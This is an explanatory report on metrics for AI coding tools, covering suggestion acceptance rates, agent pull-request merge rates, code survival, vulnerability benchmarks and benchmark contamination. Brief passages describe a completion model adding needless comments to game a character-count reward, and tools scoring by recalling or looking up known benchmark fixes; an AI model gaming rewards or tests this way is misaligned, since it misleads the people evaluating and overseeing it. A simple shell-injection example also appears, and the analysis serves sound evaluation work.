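"Still present" also needs a definition. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) used a strict one, which requires the accepted text to be unchanged, and a looser one, which allows edits to less than a third of it. Ten minutes after acceptance, about 48% of Copilot's completions met the strict definition and 76% met the looser one.

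### A worked example

Suppose two completion tools produce these figures:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 400 |
| Suggestions accepted | 300 | 180 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 45% |
| Accepted code still present after half an hour | 70% | 90% |
| Accepted suggestions still present | 210 | 162 |
| Still present, as a share of those shown | 21% | 40.5% |

B scores higher on every rate, but A's users read 600 more suggestions and end up with 48 more that last, or one for every 12.5 extra readings. Which tool is better depends partly on how long developers spend reading suggestions. If reading a suggestion takes two seconds and a lasting one saves ten, A's net saving is 100 seconds (2,100 saved minus 2,000 spent reading) and B's is 820 (1,620 minus 800). If reading takes half a second, A's net saving is larger, at 1,600 seconds to B's 1,420.

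The length of the suggestions could change the result again. If A's lasting suggestions average 30 characters and B's average 50, A has contributed 6,300 characters and B 8,100. Comparing 210 with 162 is also fair only if both groups did the same amount of programming. If A's users worked twice as many hours, B has more lasting suggestions per hour.

### What the dashboards count

Vendors' dashboards apply these definitions with their own rules. GitHub reports a completion acceptance rate for Copilot that follows the standard formula. Its exported data also has a wider count of acceptances, which includes code blocks from chat. Clicking the Copy button beside a block adds one to this count, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not. The count can therefore include code that a developer only pasted into a message to a colleague.

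The formula works badly for agents, because they edit files without waiting for the user to accept each change. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* includes a sample report in which agent edits added 2,342 lines, with zero lines suggested and zero acceptances. In the same report, the chat panel suggested 86 lines and added 5. Dividing all the lines added by all the lines suggested gives an "acceptance rate" of about 2,700%.

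The counting rules also change. Until July, Copilot's command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the tool now reports them, and newer versions no longer count the same edit twice, once as a suggestion and once as an acceptance. A company that compares its June figures with its August ones may see a shift even if its developers worked the same way.

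For Claude Code, Anthropic defines the "suggestion accept rate" as the percentage of the agent's proposed file edits that users accept. A separate count of accepted lines does not subtract lines that are later deleted. Swarmia, which sells engineering dashboards, warns in its *Claude Code activity breakdown* that an engineer could accept 200 lines while producing a ten-line pull request.

Anthropic also reports how many merged pull requests contain code from Claude Code. It compares the lines in each pull request with sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after, and excludes code that developers have substantially rewritten. Anthropic calls the result deliberately conservative. That may be true of the line count, but a 500-line pull request counts as "with Claude Code" if even one line matches.

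Other vendors change the denominator. Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics* counts an unaccepted suggestion only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. If a tool shows 1,000 suggestions, users accept 300, and another 250 disappear before the cutoff because the user kept typing, excluding those 250 raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 40%. The editor maker JetBrains describes its acceptance rate as accepted suggestions out of total generated lines.

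JetBrains and Cursor also report the share of committed code that AI wrote. Cursor's *Usage Analytics* credits Cursor with the lines it can match to Cursor's output and labels everything else, including code from rival AI tools, "Other". This share measures how much people use a tool, and a company can raise it by telling staff to use the tool more.

### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

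The main evidence for acceptance rate as a metric is a study by Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub. In early 2022 they sent a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs covering about four weeks. The survey asked how far people agreed with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the answers into one productivity score. Over the four weeks, the average respondent saw about 1,870 suggestions and accepted 504.

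Of the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate correlated best with the score for how productive people felt. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score. Accepted characters per opportunity had a correlation of 0.19. Retention, the share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes, had no correlation with the score.

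Ziegler and colleagues' explanation is that developers can use a suggestion as a template and then rewrite it, in which case retention undercounts the tool's value. Another possibility is that people enjoy pressing Tab, as Nick argues for Codeium, which had a competing metric to promote. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it measured only how productive people felt, which can be misleading. In an earlier METR study, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that they were faster.

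The study also showed that acceptance depends on the user. Among US users, the rate was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. People accepted more at the times when they usually programmed, so part of the difference comes from who is using the tool at those times. Experience with the tool seems to matter too. ITPro's *GitHub*, an early report on Copilot's figures, put acceptance at 28.9% in users' first three months and close to 34% in the sixth. Some of the rise may be learning, and some may be that people who disliked the tool had stopped using it. In either case, a tool on a one-month trial is at a disadvantage against one the team has used for six months.

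### How eagerly a tool suggests

A vendor can raise its acceptance rate without improving the model, by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose a model has 1,000 chances to suggest something. On 500 of them the developer would accept with a probability of 10%, on 300 with a probability of 30% and on 200 with a probability of 60%. The rate then depends on the cut-off below which the tool shows nothing:

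| Cut-off | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| 25% | 500 | 210 | 42% |
| 50% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor built such a cut-off into Tab, its completion model. In their simplified version, the model gets 0.75 points in training for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model gains from showing one only when p is above 25%.

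The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if developers programmed as much as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions. They had fewer bad ones to ignore, which is an improvement, but a reader who saw only the 28% figure might think the tool was contributing more code.

Some changes raise the acceptance rate without helping users. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a vendor could cut each suggestion in half and offer the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users accept three suggestions out of ten, the split would produce six acceptances and still seven rejections, raising the rate from 30% to 46%.

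GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for accepted and retained characters, among other measures. However, a model can raise these character counts by writing more. An early version of the new training rewarded long completions too much, and the model began adding unnecessary comments until GitHub penalised them.

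### Five agents and 7,156 pull requests

The most careful comparison of merge rates for agents is *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026). It started with 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and kept the 7,156 that were closed, belonged to projects with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Its acceptance rate is the share of these pull requests that were merged.

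| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, whole period | Merged, shared 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

The last column controls for time by including only the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active. Devin's pull requests went back to December 2024, whereas Codex's began in May 2025. With this restriction, Devin drew level with Copilot, and the gap between Devin and Codex shrank from 16 points to 12.

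The researchers also controlled for the type of task, because maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only about 66% of new features and bug fixes. An agent whose work was 80% documentation and 20% bug fixes would have about 79% of it merged, while an equally good agent with the opposite mix would have about 69% merged. The real mixes were much closer. Documentation made up between 8.6% and 16.9% of each agent's work, a difference that changes the overall rate by little more than a point. The shares of bug fixes and features varied widely between agents, but maintainers merged both at nearly the same rate. Task type therefore probably explains little of the gap between Codex and Devin.

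Separating the tasks still showed where the agents differed. Maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. On changes to tests, Devin was slightly ahead, at 64.7% to 59.6%. The researchers ran 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on single task types, with a strict significance threshold because a few would otherwise look significant by chance. Six met the threshold, five on bug fixes and one on new features.

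Pinna and colleagues did not control for the project or the user, and they say that a few unusually strict or lenient projects could make differences look more certain than they are. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews and those from Codex 1.39, which might reflect harder tasks, stricter projects or worse code. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the sample. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, 12 points above the figure in the table. That difference is larger than the gap between Codex and Copilot. The data end in July 2025, so the ranking covers agents that vendors have since changed.

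### Accepting without reading

A merge is weak evidence of quality if nobody looked at the code. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. For 54.5% of them, GitHub showed no human reviewer other than the author. The reviewed share was 79.5% for Copilot, 70.7% for Cursor and 44.4% for Claude Code. In an earlier sample, reported in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), the unreviewed share was 44.3% and the median time from opening to merging was 11 minutes for Codex.

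A developer who reads the code in an editor and then merges it leaves no review on GitHub, so these figures don't prove that the code went unread. They do show that a merge can mean a colleague approved the code when one agent is used, but only that the user did when another is. Pinna and colleagues require a comment from somebody else, which excludes many of the merges that only the user approved. This makes their rates more meaningful but less typical of how people use agents.

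In LeadDev's article *The rise* (2025), Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns that developers may accept more suggestions just to look productive if their employers monitor the acceptance rate.

The acceptance rate also depends on who uses the tool. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users in which junior developers were more likely to accept completions and senior developers were more likely to accept an agent's edits. A vendor with mostly senior customers would therefore tend to report a higher rate for its agent, even if the agent was no better than a rival's. Senior developers may write better instructions, choose more suitable tasks or be quicker to trust their own reading of the code, but the acceptance data don't show which of these reasons explain the difference.

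### Retention after the merge

Whether code survives for months should reveal more than whether it was merged, but it is harder to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed the code from 1,470 agent pull requests and 1,332 human ones in 215 open-source projects until somebody changed it or 2025 ended. By then, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, counting each pull request equally.

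The researchers compared the two groups using a hazard ratio, which measures how likely one group's lines are to change at any moment relative to the other's. The ratio was 0.83, so agent lines were about 17% less likely to change. When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer significant. To show why the weighting matters, the researchers invented an example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the lines changed, but only 1% of the pull requests did.

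Other studies reached different conclusions. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that lines written by agents and humans disappeared at similar rates, but that bug fixes affected agent lines 49% more often. Another team found that human lines lasted longer, over periods of up to three weeks, than those of every agent it examined.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how much such verdicts depend on method by running 88 versions of the analysis on its own data. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, almost every version showed the code surviving longer than human code, though not all the differences were significant. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only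 3 still did after the researchers allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together in a single commit.

The reasons for changes are just as hard to establish. Researchers often sort commits by keywords in their messages. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, a search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive work, such as testing and security, from about 4% to 29.7% for agent code. In the later study, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller's result on bug fixes also depended on the classification method.

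Even a reliable retention figure is only a rough guide to quality. Developers change good code to add features, and bad code can survive because nobody uses it or wants to risk changing it. This research suggests that teams don't routinely throw away the agent code they merge, but the results depend too much on method to rank one product above another.

### What random assignment would repair

The best argument for acceptance data is that it is easy to collect and comes from real work. The editor records it automatically, and nobody has to write tasks or tests. Offline test results don't always hold up in real use. Ziegler and colleagues cite a Microsoft completion tool that included the right answer among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in offline tests but 70% in use. Acceptance data works best for comparing small changes to one product. Cursor gives different versions of its harness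 to different users and compares the versions' Keep Rates, so the definition, the interface and the mix of users stay the same.

Comparing two vendors' published rates has none of these safeguards. Random assignment would fix part of the problem. If a company randomly decides which developers get which tool, experience, programming languages and types of task should balance out, provided the groups are large enough. Randomly choosing the tool for each task instead lets each developer serve as their own comparison, although what they learn from one tool may help them with the other. Field studies in companies also keep the work realistic. MIT Sloan describes one by Demirer and colleagues on the introduction of an AI assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Less experienced developers took up the tool more and gained more from it, so a comparison can easily mislead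 if the two tools have different kinds of users.

Even with random assignment, developers may accept code without reading it, and accepted code can fail its tests or contain a security hole. The acceptance rate also still depends on how many suggestions each tool shows. Dividing by something the tool can't affect, such as developer-weeks or assigned tasks, avoids that problem. If a company had randomly given tools A and B to two equal groups for the same week, the 210 and 162 lasting suggestions would be a fair comparison of volume, but the 30% and 45% rates would still partly reflect how often each tool made a suggestion.

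## Measuring security: how often generated code is vulnerable

Code can pass its tests and a review and still let an attacker in. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had six agents rebuild a Java service that runs a server's mount command, which attaches storage, on paths that users have saved. Four agents passed the arguments to the command as a list. The other two joined them into one line of text and sent it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. All six versions passed the 12 functional tests. But if a user saves the path "/data; echo hello", the two shell versions also run the echo command, and an attacker could run a harmful command the same way.

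The vulnerability rate is the share of generated answers that contain a security weakness like this one. To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know which weaknesses the testers counted, how they looked for them and what they divided by.

### What counts as a weakness

Most studies take their definitions from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming mistake kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. The mistake in the mount service is CWE-78, OS command injection. CVE numbers look similar but identify particular flaws in particular products. Testers often pick weaknesses from MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous.

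The CWE catalogue is a tree, with broad categories at the top and specific mistakes at the bottom, so one flaw can have several numbers. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a short C program that asks how many items a shopping list will have and reserves memory for that many without checking the answer. This is improper input validation (CWE-20), and more specifically a failure to check a quantity (CWE-1284). It is also excessive memory allocation (CWE-789) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). The program mishandles negative numbers too (CWE-190). One tester might report one vulnerable program and another five weaknesses, so counts of vulnerable answers are easier to compare than counts of weaknesses.

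A weakness isn't always exploitable. Pearce and colleagues counted code as vulnerable if it showed the characteristics of a CWE, whether or not an attacker could reach it. The shopping-list flaw matters on a public website but does little harm in a script that only its author runs.

### How testers look for it

A static scanner checks code against a set of rules without running it. Scanners are cheap and apply the same rules to every answer, but they raise false alarms, for example over a shell command built from text that only the programmer can change. They also miss flaws that have no recognisable pattern. For example, if a page shows one customer's invoices to another because the code lacks an access check, a scanner misses the flaw because its rules don't specify who may see which invoices.

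Security tests run the program on hostile input and check what happens. The tests for the mount service save a path ending in "; echo" and a marker word, trigger the mount and look for the marker. Security tests can be as faulty as functional tests. Wu, Ge and colleagues rewrote the tests for the public vulnerabilities in their benchmark because many of the originals searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by including those words in a comment. To check the final tests, they pasted each complete fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the tests to still reject the code. They also describe a test in an older benchmark, SALLM, that looks for an error message after an attempt to delete a protected file but never checks that the file is still there.

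A working exploit is the strongest evidence of a flaw, because the tester has broken in. *BaxBench* (2025) attacks model-written web applications, for instance by trying to steal secrets or overwrite files through a ZIP-conversion feature. But a failed attack shows only that this attack didn't work. Exploits and security tests overlap, since many security tests replay a known attack.

Experts can judge whether code breaks an unwritten rule, so they are useful where scanners fail. Pearce and colleagues manually reviewed the weaknesses that their scanner couldn't check. Expert review is expensive, and two reviewers may disagree.

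Most of these studies test only for the weakness that each task was built around, so "secure" in their tables means that the testers didn't find that weakness. SecureAgentBench runs a scanner alongside its attacks to look for other weaknesses.

### What the rate is divided by

Suppose two tools each attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Working answers | 80 | 50 |
| Working but vulnerable | 40 | 15 |
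| Working and secure | 40 | 35 |
| Vulnerable, as a share of all tasks | 40% | 15% |
| Vulnerable, as a share of working answers | 50% | 30% |
| Working and secure, as a share of all tasks | 40% | 35% |

B has the lower vulnerability rate on either denominator, yet A produces more answers that are both working and secure. The last row follows from the pass rate and the vulnerability rate among working answers:

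working-and-secure share = pass rate × (1 − vulnerability rate among working answers)

For A this is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.

Dividing the number of vulnerable answers by the number of tasks makes a tool look safer when it fails, because an empty answer contains no weakness. A tool that did nothing would have a vulnerability rate of 0%. Dividing the number of weaknesses by lines of code makes a tool look safer when it writes longer code. Suppose 50% of tool A's working answers and 30% of tool B's are vulnerable, with one weakness in each vulnerable answer. If A's working answers average 50 lines and B's average 20, A has 10 weaknesses per 1,000 lines and B has 15. A looks safer only because it writes more code for the same job.

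Benchmarks also use the same label for different measures. In LSCBench, a benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues, "SecPass" is the share of tasks that pass the security tests, whether or not the code works. In SusVibes, another benchmark, the code must also work to count.

### Short scenarios: the 40% and 45% figures

The best-known vulnerability rate comes from the 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues. They wrote 89 incomplete programs in Python, C and the hardware language Verilog, most of them designed so that a naive completion could contain one particular weakness. GitHub Copilot, then in preview, generated up to 25 completions for each. After discarding those that didn't compile, the researchers found about 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs vulnerable. They used GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, wherever it could detect the planned weakness, and didn't test whether the programs worked.

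That 40% applies to situations designed to elicit mistakes from Copilot. Others often omit this condition when they repeat the figure. eu-LISA, for example, reports it as the share of Copilot's completions that contained vulnerabilities.

The security company Veracode uses the same idea in a regular survey. It gives models 80 short tasks, each with a secure and an insecure way to write the code. In 2025 the models chose the insecure way 45% of the time. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) turned this into a headline about "nearly half of all development tasks", although the survey covered only those 80 selected tasks.

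Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, and concludes that progress has stalled. That average doesn't show how well the best models do. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the security checks, while six of the 11 newly tested models passed 50% to 53%. Veracode also says that small, medium and large models all average between 51% and 53%. Those averages are all below 56%, so the two statements must describe different sets of results.

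The choice of weaknesses also affects the average. The tasks cover four types of vulnerability, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of only 15% on one of them, cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that an attacker has planted. If the four types count equally, the other three must average about 70%, which is the more relevant figure for a company whose software never produces web pages.

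Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so it benefits when buyers worry about them. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but the study's design doesn't support its slogans about AI code in general. The study also checked whether the code had correct syntax, not whether it worked, so its results can't show what share of the code was both working and secure.

### Whole programs and real projects

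Later benchmarks also test whether the code works. BaxBench combines 28 scenarios for server applications with different programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that BaxBench's attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests agents on 186 cases from open-source Python projects in which a developer wrote a feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed. For each case, the researchers went back to the code before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The agent's version had to pass functional tests and tests for the original flaw.

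Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness had the best functional result, solving 57.0% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its answers were both working and secure, so 79.3% of its working answers were vulnerable. The abstract reports that 57% of solutions are correct and "only 11.8% are secure", which a reader could easily take to mean 11.8% of the correct solutions, when the share of those that are secure is 20.7%.

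These flaws can be subtle. In one task from Django, an agent had to write the function that checks a password. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, so an attacker who timed the responses could learn which usernames exist.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to separate security from general ability by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved. They called Gemini 2.5 Pro the most secure model because 30.4% of its answers to these tasks were secure, against 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Gemini solved so few tasks that the shared set had at most 37 in any of the three harnesses, and at most 24 in one of them, which is too few to call a model the most secure. Over the whole benchmark in SWE-agent, Claude produced nearly twice as many working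 and secure answers as Gemini.

### The newest results

LSCBench, published in October, is the broadest of these benchmarks. Wu, Ge and colleagues started with 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 from Java applications by security experts. They turned each into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding up to about 8,000 lines of the project. The instructions never mention security. Five models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, all without internet access.

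| Model | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable, among working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

Kimi K3 has the highest pass rate but the lowest share of answers that both work and are secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 have the same vulnerability rate among working answers, but GLM-5.3 solves more tasks, so it produces more code that is safe to use. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by two tasks, 113 to 111. The results aren't independent, since each vulnerability appears in three tasks.

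Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and the instructions. The researchers see no sign that this helped the model, since it ranked in the middle, but that ranking can't rule out a small advantage.

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes on commercial products and publishes functional and security scores side by side. When its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) covered 21 combinations of harness and model, Cursor with GPT-5.5 and Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best functional score at 84.9%. However, 24.0% of the answers from Cursor with GPT-5.5 were both working and secure, compared with 11.2% from Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6.

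Its September results, from Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, and Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), are the highest so far:

| Coding tool | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable, among working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
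| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |

Endor Labs counts an answer as a failure if its checks suggest that the model copied or remembered the known fix. It also leaves out tasks whose security tests depend on details that nobody could reasonably guess. These rules changed some scores considerably, and the firm revised Fable 5.1's score from 37.4% to 36.9% within days. Like Veracode, it sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Even so, Wu, Ge and colleagues also found that most working answers from leading agents fail a security test when the task comes from a known vulnerability.

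### Why the numbers disagree

**Selection of tasks.** Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files with signs of AI authorship in public GitHub projects. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. That is far below 40%, mainly because most ordinary files don't involve passwords, databases or uploads, and developers may have fixed some flaws before publishing. eu-LISA says the scan found 4,241 weaknesses, so the same results could also be reported as 55 weaknesses per 100 files.

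By contrast, every task in SusVibes and LSCBench comes from a place where somebody once wrote a vulnerability, so a working-and-secure share of 25% on LSCBench doesn't mean that three quarters of everything the agent writes is unsafe or broken.

A scanner's false alarms inflate the measured rate of vulnerable code most when real flaws are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 70% of vulnerable answers and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones. If 10% of answers are really vulnerable, it flags 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 20.5%, about twice the true rate. If 50% are vulnerable, it flags 42.5%, which is too low. Two tools with true rates of 10% and 50% would therefore look much closer than they are.

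*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically have no matching human code to compare with. This matters especially in SusVibes because the original developers got the security wrong in all 186 tasks, so their first attempts would score zero by construction. An agent that scores 11.8% has done badly in absolute terms, but the benchmark can't show that it does worse than people.

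Studies that include people give mixed results. Asare and colleagues, whose work *Beyond Passing Tests* summarises, gave Copilot situations in which human developers had introduced C and C++ vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, but introduced flaws less consistently than the humans had. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people working with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those working without one, but were more confident that it was secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, partly conflicts with that result. eu-LISA describes a large comparison of Python and Java code that found AI code more vulnerable on average. None of these studies tested current agents, so it is still unclear how those agents compare with human developers.

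**Languages and types of weakness.** SusVibes and the Endor Labs version contain only Python projects. In LSCBench, the six models together produced working and secure answers on 29.8% of the Python tasks, 30.0% of the C tasks and 10.4% of the PHP tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the types of weakness in each language's tasks. The C tasks are mostly about memory errors, which the agent can often prevent with a simple check in the code it is writing. Of the answers to memory-error tasks, 34.3% were working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks about exposing private information. The same agents would therefore look safer on a benchmark with more memory-error tasks.

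Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence in the prompt, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The same share rose by about 16 points each for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and by one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pass rates hardly changed.

The hints in SusVibes helped much less, but its baseline prompt already included a general security reminder. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks where its code was both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. Asking it to identify the likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5% but lowered the pass rate by 7 percentage points. Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow security best practices, so its scores shouldn't be compared directly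 with the main LSCBench results, where agents received no such advice.

A reminder can't supply a rule that nobody has written down. In one LSCBench task, taken from the model-serving program LocalAI, the agent had to write code that fetches content from an address the user supplies. The secure version refuses to read files outside one directory. The instructions don't mention that limit, and all six models wrote code that would read any file on the server. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified treated tests for unstated requirements as faults in the benchmark, but security benchmarks include such tests deliberately, on the theory that a competent developer would think of the requirements. Whether that is fair depends on the rule, because any careful programmer should check for hostile input, but only someone who knows the system can say which files are private.

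### Choosing a design and a headline figure

The question a buyer wants to answer determines which design to look for:

| Question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Does a model choose the safe way to write a familiar piece of code? | Short scenarios that each invite one weakness |
| Which agent should write security-sensitive features? | Tasks in real projects, with hidden functional and security tests |
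| How much insecure AI code is already in use? | A scan of published files, with human files from the same projects for comparison |
| Does a tool make our developers' code less safe? | A randomised trial with a group that works without the tool |
| Does a security instruction help? | The same tasks, with and without the instruction |

The best single figure for comparing coding tools is the share of all tasks for which a tool writes code that works and is secure. The denominator is the same for every tool, whereas the vulnerability rate among working answers is divided by a number that varies by tool. A tool that writes nothing scores zero, and writing longer code doesn't help. The figure also matches what buyers want from a tool.

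The working-and-secure share treats a vulnerable answer the same as a broken one, although developers usually notice broken code, while a vulnerable answer looks finished. In the invented example, suppose each working and secure answer adds 1 point and each vulnerable answer subtracts c points for the expected harm to users. A then scores 40 − 40c and B scores 35 − 15c, so B is the better tool if c is more than 0.2, despite its lower share. Thorough review lowers c because fewer of the flaws reach users.

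A published comparison should therefore give the pass rate next to the working-and-secure share, so that readers can subtract to find the share that works but is vulnerable. In the Endor Labs results for GPT-5.5, 24.0% of Cursor's answers and 22.4% of Codex's were working and secure, which is probably a difference of three tasks. Another 60.9% of Cursor's answers and 40.2% of Codex's worked but were vulnerable. A team that reviews every change closely might still choose Cursor, but a team that merges whatever passes its tests would be taking on about 50% more vulnerabilities for almost no gain in secure code.

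## Keeping the answers out: contamination and run-time leakage

The pass rates so far, including those for security, accurately measure coding ability only if the tool worked out its answers. But a benchmark built from old bug reports uses bugs that somebody has already fixed, and a tool can obtain the fix in two ways. The model may have seen it in training, which researchers call contamination, or the tool may find it during the test, in the project's files or on the web, which is run-time leakage. A high score then partly reflects recalling or looking up existing fixes, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

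### Searching the training data

The most direct test for contamination is to look for the benchmark's solutions in the training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, did this for HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They compared each known solution with the training data by counting the character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and by running a plagiarism detector from programming courses that ignores variable names. They treated a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect match.

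Researchers found 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's in the Pile, a large public collection of text. In the Stack, a collection of source code, they found 18.9% and 20.8%. HumanEval's makers had written their problems by hand to avoid this, but a short function can be written in only a limited number of ways. A match can therefore be a coincidence, though it still makes the problem easier for the model.

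StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training data (the top tenth) and 22% of those whose solutions resembled it least (the bottom tenth). Models trained on the Pile generally did worse on the problems StarCoderBase had seen than on the rest, so those problems weren't simply easier. When Riddell and colleagues removed the problems with similar code in the training data, StarCoderBase's lead over another model, Pythia, shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9, but the ranking of the three models they tested stayed the same.

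### What current models can recite

Outsiders can't repeat this search for the leading commercial models because the makers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to question the models instead. OpenAI had a reason to try this after GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added edit_only around version 4.1, a detail from the project's later release notes.

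OpenAI's probe, which it published in February 2026 along with its audit of the tests, worked like this for each task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then questioned one of three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.
2. It had 15 turns, and could change its prompts in response to the model's replies.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
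4. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, so another judge checked the strong cases for that. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that it published.

All three models had memorised some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and part of its one-line summary. It named the right file and method in Django and wrote the condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It quoted the four lines that the fix removed and the comment above them, word for word.
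- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. The task was the Django bug that let usernames end in an invisible newline.

OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model could recite, so nobody can use the probe to correct a score. A model that recites a fix under 15 rounds of questioning also may not use that fix when solving the task normally. The probe does show that a vendor can't dismiss only its rivals' scores as contaminated. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix.

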